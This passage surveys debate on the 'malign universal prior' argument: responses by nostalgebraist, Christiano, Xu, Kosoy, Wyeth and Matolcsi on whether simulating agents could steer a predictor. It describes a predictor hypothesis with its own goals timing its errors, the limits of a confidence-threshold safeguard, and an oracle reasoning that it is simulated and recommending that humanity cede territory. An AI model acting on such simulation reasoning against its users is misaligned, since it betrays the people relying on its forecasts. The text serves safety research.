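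A simpler remedy is to exclude every program that runs for more than a fixed number of steps. One reader of Wyeth's post proposed a predictor that gives equal weight to all programs up to some length and running time. Its total error exceeds that of any efficient program in this class by at most about that program's length in bits. Another participant replied that the time limit would usually exclude our own universe too. The predictor would then have to find shortcuts, and one of them might be a program with goals of its own, which could choose when to make its few errors. The bound doesn't prevent this because it limits only the total error, not when the errors occur.

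### Can the argument reach a predictor that exists?

Agents in a computable universe can't simulate anyone who uses the exact prior, so they would have to study people who use something computable. In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, nostalgebraist asks whether the agents could influence those people's predictions, and gives two reasons to doubt it.

One obstacle for the agents is that they would have to simulate themselves. The predictor they are studying runs many programs, and one of these must be the agents' universe, since otherwise nothing they do can affect its forecasts. When they simulate the predictor, they therefore also simulate a copy of themselves. The copy runs more slowly than they do because the simulation must also compute distant galaxies and the predictor's other programs. If it runs a million times more slowly, it reaches its thousandth year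 when the agents reach their billionth. By the time the simulation shows the predictor reading their channel, the reading is far in the agents' past and they can no longer change it. nostalgebraist grants that they might predict the reading instead of simulating it, but to choose what to print, they would need to predict the other universe over an extremely long period.

His other reason is that people want answers in a reasonable time. Any method they use in practice will favour fast programs, and a program that computes a whole universe before it prints anything is very slow. So the agents can't influence a practical predictor, even though they can work out what it does. They can influence the universal prior, but they can't work out how to use that influence.

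A commenter replied that people can often manipulate a process without being able to carry it out. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess which signals it trusts without setting up a second government with ten copies of the experts. The commenter also denied that all good prediction favours speed, since physicists accept theories that would take an immense time to simulate in full. The agents could approximate the prior as well as possible, and theorists could study the ideal case first and correct for the differences later. But the commenter conceded that agents inside a predictor couldn't outdo its other hypotheses if the predictor already made the best possible use of its computing power.

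nostalgebraist answered that some idealisations leave out exactly what determines the result. The layer of air next to an aeroplane wing is very thin, but a calculation that ignores it gets the forces on the wing badly wrong. He suspects that computability matters in the same way here, because the idealised argument involves a prior that contains agents who know that same prior. In a system that refers to itself like this, a small change in one place has to fit with its own consequences all the way round, so an approximate version may behave quite differently or not exist.

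His objection is weaker when people only reason about the universal prior. Christiano argued that someone who used mathematics to estimate features of the prior would face the same problem, even in a computable universe. The agents would then need to anticipate that person's conclusion, which may take much less work than running a predictor.

Xu describes how people could make the agents' work harder by letting some very precise historical data determine which universal machine they use. Agents who couldn't simulate that history exactly wouldn't know which machine to prepare for. If the Life program took 96 bytes on the chosen machine instead of 6, the agents' program would be 720 bits longer, and their lead would fall from 933 bits to 213 if nothing else changed. But agents with enough computing power could still simulate the history, and agents in different universes might coordinate so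 that each group covers different machines.

### Removing the output channel

In another review of Xu's post, the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy argued that the problem would affect any reasoner with three features, whether or not it uses the universal prior: it prefers simple explanations, it is intelligent enough to study which civilisations arise in simple universes, and its hypotheses refer directly to its own observations. She calls the last feature "cartesian", after Descartes. By her argument, the problem could also affect a reasoner that uses a speed prior, since it can have all three features.

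She illustrates this with a story about a being that wakes up without memories, surrounded by wizards who have summoned it to save their world. It soon understands that world's laws, but they don't explain why it is the summoned being rather than a milkmaid or a clump of water in the sea. A hypothesis about simulators does explain this, because simulators who wanted to influence the being would simulate its point of view and store the result where it is simplest to specify. The being concludes that the simulators are its real summoners and tries to satisfy them.

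The being lacks a short bridge rule, Kosoy's term for a rule that connects a universe to one agent's observations. A bridge rule plays the same role as an output channel. According to Kosoy, the simulators' hypothesis gets more weight because its bridge rule takes fewer bits.

Her proposal, infra-Bayesian physicalism, does not use bridge rules. Infra-Bayesianism allows a hypothesis to describe some features of the world and leave the rest unspecified, which helps a predictor that is too small to simulate its whole world. In the physicalist version, a hypothesis describes a physical world together with the outputs of programs. A single procedure, shared by all hypotheses, then determines which programs that world is running, and the agent looks for its own program among them.

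The intended hypothesis then no longer needs the 111 + d bits for the camera. If the agents still need as many bits to single out our laws as the intended hypothesis needs to state them, they no longer save any bits, and they still have to describe their own universe. Kosoy claims only that hypotheses about simulators lose their astronomical advantage, not that they disappear.

This matters for a safeguard she calls a confidence threshold, in which a predictor answers only when all the hypotheses with substantial weight agree, and otherwise asks for help. If the predictor checks only hypotheses within 30 bits of the leading one, it will miss the intended program if that program is 933 bits behind. Extending the threshold to 933 bits would include so many programs that some would nearly always disagree, and the predictor would hardly ever answer.

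Christiano agreed that removing bridge rules takes away one of the agents' advantages, but said they would still gain weight by concentrating on decisions that matter. He doubted that Kosoy's change alone would bring the intended hypothesis within about 30 bits of the leading one. Kosoy asked what the agents' hypothesis could then explain about the laws of physics that the true hypothesis couldn't.

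Christiano preferred to start from decisions, choosing the action with the best expected consequences and using induction only to learn how actions and consequences are related. Hypotheses about simulators might still dominate a person's forecasts of their own experiences, but they wouldn't dominate the things that person cared about. Kosoy said her theory does something similar, since it evaluates whole policies and doesn't forecast an agent's own experience in the usual sense. Christiano wasn't sure what the theory added to other approaches that judge policies by their consequences.

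Kosoy's proposal also depends on results she hasn't proved. She suspects that two physicalist agents in the same universe must converge on the same beliefs, but she has neither a proof nor an exact statement of the theorem. If she is right, a predictor and its users would agree about whether they were in a simulation. Physicalism wouldn't rule out simulators if there were good evidence for them. For example, if their preferences explained the precise value of the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, Kosoy thinks it would be rational to take the simulators into account.

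### A prior over worlds that contain the predictor

A simpler idea, sometimes called the embedded prior, is to weight each universe program by its length and discard the universes that don't contain the predictor with its present data. The weight doesn't depend on an output channel, and the predictor's existence needs no explanation because every remaining universe contains it. Under the ordinary universal prior, it looks like a coincidence that the channel reads from the one place where a machine uses that same data to make forecasts.

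But the agents' universe also contains the predictor if they simulate it. By Xu's figures, the program for their universe takes about 128 bits, while the program for ours takes 160,000. If a universe only has to contain the predictor somewhere, the agents win by a far larger margin than before. The short program that runs all programs does better still, although it predicts nothing by itself, as an earlier section showed.

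A universe must therefore divide its weight among the predictors it contains. If the agents simulate 2^k different predictors and their universe divides its weight equally, each simulation gets k bits less. The rule could also favour predictors that are easier to find, but that would bring back the penalty for specifying a predictor's location. Equal division doesn't depend on location, but it doesn't work if the universe contains infinitely many predictors. Either way, the embedded prior changes the penalty for an observer's place in the universe but doesn't remove it.

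### Wyeth's change of mind

Wyeth used to reject Christiano's argument because he thought reasoning from the universal prior was correct. If the prior gave a high probability to being in a simulation whose owners might interfere, he thought people should take that possibility seriously too, and he did not count this as manipulation of the prior. In April 2025 he wrote that he had partly changed his mind after conversations at a conference, particularly with the researcher Sam Eisenstat.

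He was persuaded because the universal prior does not favor data that reach a predictor inside the universe. Anyone who makes forecasts about our universe is part of it, and already knows that their data come from a sensor or a brain and not from the middle of a star. The intended program needs bits to specify this fact, while the agents' program gets much of it without extra bits, so under the prior, something we take for granted counts as evidence for the agents.

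Wyeth compares this to an argument for the existence of God. The argument is that it would be surprising to find yourself a thinking being instead of a rock, unless a thinking being had made the universe and wanted you in it. He regards this surprise as a mistake, but one built into the universal prior.

Wyeth still sees many obstacles to the agents' influence. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* says that their universe must be simple and must produce intelligent life without a built-in description of intelligence, since a program containing one could use it to find our predictor directly. Life must also appear fairly early. Its descendants need enormous computing power and a strong interest in universes they can never visit, an interest Wyeth thinks may rest on a philosophical error. They may also have to coordinate with agents in other universes, although none of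 them can compute the prior they would all be acting through. Finally, the people they want to influence must live in a computable universe and be able to reason about the agents.

These conditions reduce the agents' weight, but Wyeth doesn't estimate by how much. Even if each of the six conditions on the agents' side had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of holding, the agents would lose about 60 bits, enough to overcome a 30-bit lead but not a 933-bit lead.

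One reply to his post used decision theory to argue that simulators run their simulations only because they expect the predictor's users to respond. Users who firmly refuse to respond give them no reason to start, which lowers the probability of being in such a simulation. Another participant objected that people need a model of their situation before they can decide how to act, and that the model comes from the prior. False hypotheses in a prior look like ordinary beliefs about the world, so people wouldn't know which ones to ignore. The refusal also works only if the simulators can foresee it.

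### The argument without the universal prior

Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, claims that the same problem can arise even when program lengths play no role. He imagines an honest and extremely intelligent oracle that predicts the observable results of decisions. Humanity asks whether its president will be satisfied in ten years if it goes to war with its alien neighbours, and if it instead gives in to their demands for territory. On ordinary evidence, war is the better choice.

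The oracle reasons that simulating an oracle at such a moment takes little compute, so there may be millions of simulated oracles for every real one. It concludes that it is probably in a simulation run by someone who wants to influence real oracles. It also works out that most civilisations have values closer to the aliens' than to humanity's, so the simulators will probably show it a satisfied president if it recommends giving in and a dissatisfied one if it recommends war. It truthfully predicts that giving in will lead to a satisfied president, and humanity loses the territory.

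This story involves no output channel, because the simulators influence the oracle through the number of simulations they run. Matolcsi traces the mistake to two causes. The first is that the oracle and the humans have different evidence about whether they are in a simulation, since simulators who only want to influence an oracle don't need to simulate a farmer on the border. The second, which he considers more important, is that humanity asked for probabilities when it cared about expected value.

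Multiplying probabilities by the resources at stake can weaken the agents' influence even if they have nearly all the weight. Suppose there are a million simulated oracles for every real one, but a real decision affects a trillion times as many resources as a simulated one. The simulations then almost completely determine the oracle's probabilities, but after multiplying by the stakes, all million together count for only a millionth as much as the real decision. This is close to Christiano's proposal to start from decisions. However, it needs an estimate of the stakes, which a predictor of bits doesn't supply. Matolcsi notes that the stakes inside a simulation could also be large, for example if its owners control a huge universe and reward the people they simulate.

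Simply counting simulations doesn't work in an infinite universe, where there may be infinitely many oracles of both kinds. Each oracle then needs a finite weight, and Matolcsi sees the universal prior as one way to assign it. With this weighting, the simulators no longer need to run many simulations. One is enough if it is in a simple universe, at a place that takes few bits to specify.

Matolcsi finds this way of weighting moments strange. A friend who accepts it told him that humanity benefited everyone's souls by creating the hottest object in the known universe, because this made the people nearby easier to point to. Matolcsi has no better weighting to offer, and thinks the whole problem probably doesn't matter in practice for now, since there are more ordinary reasons why a truthful oracle is hard to build and dangerous to rely on.
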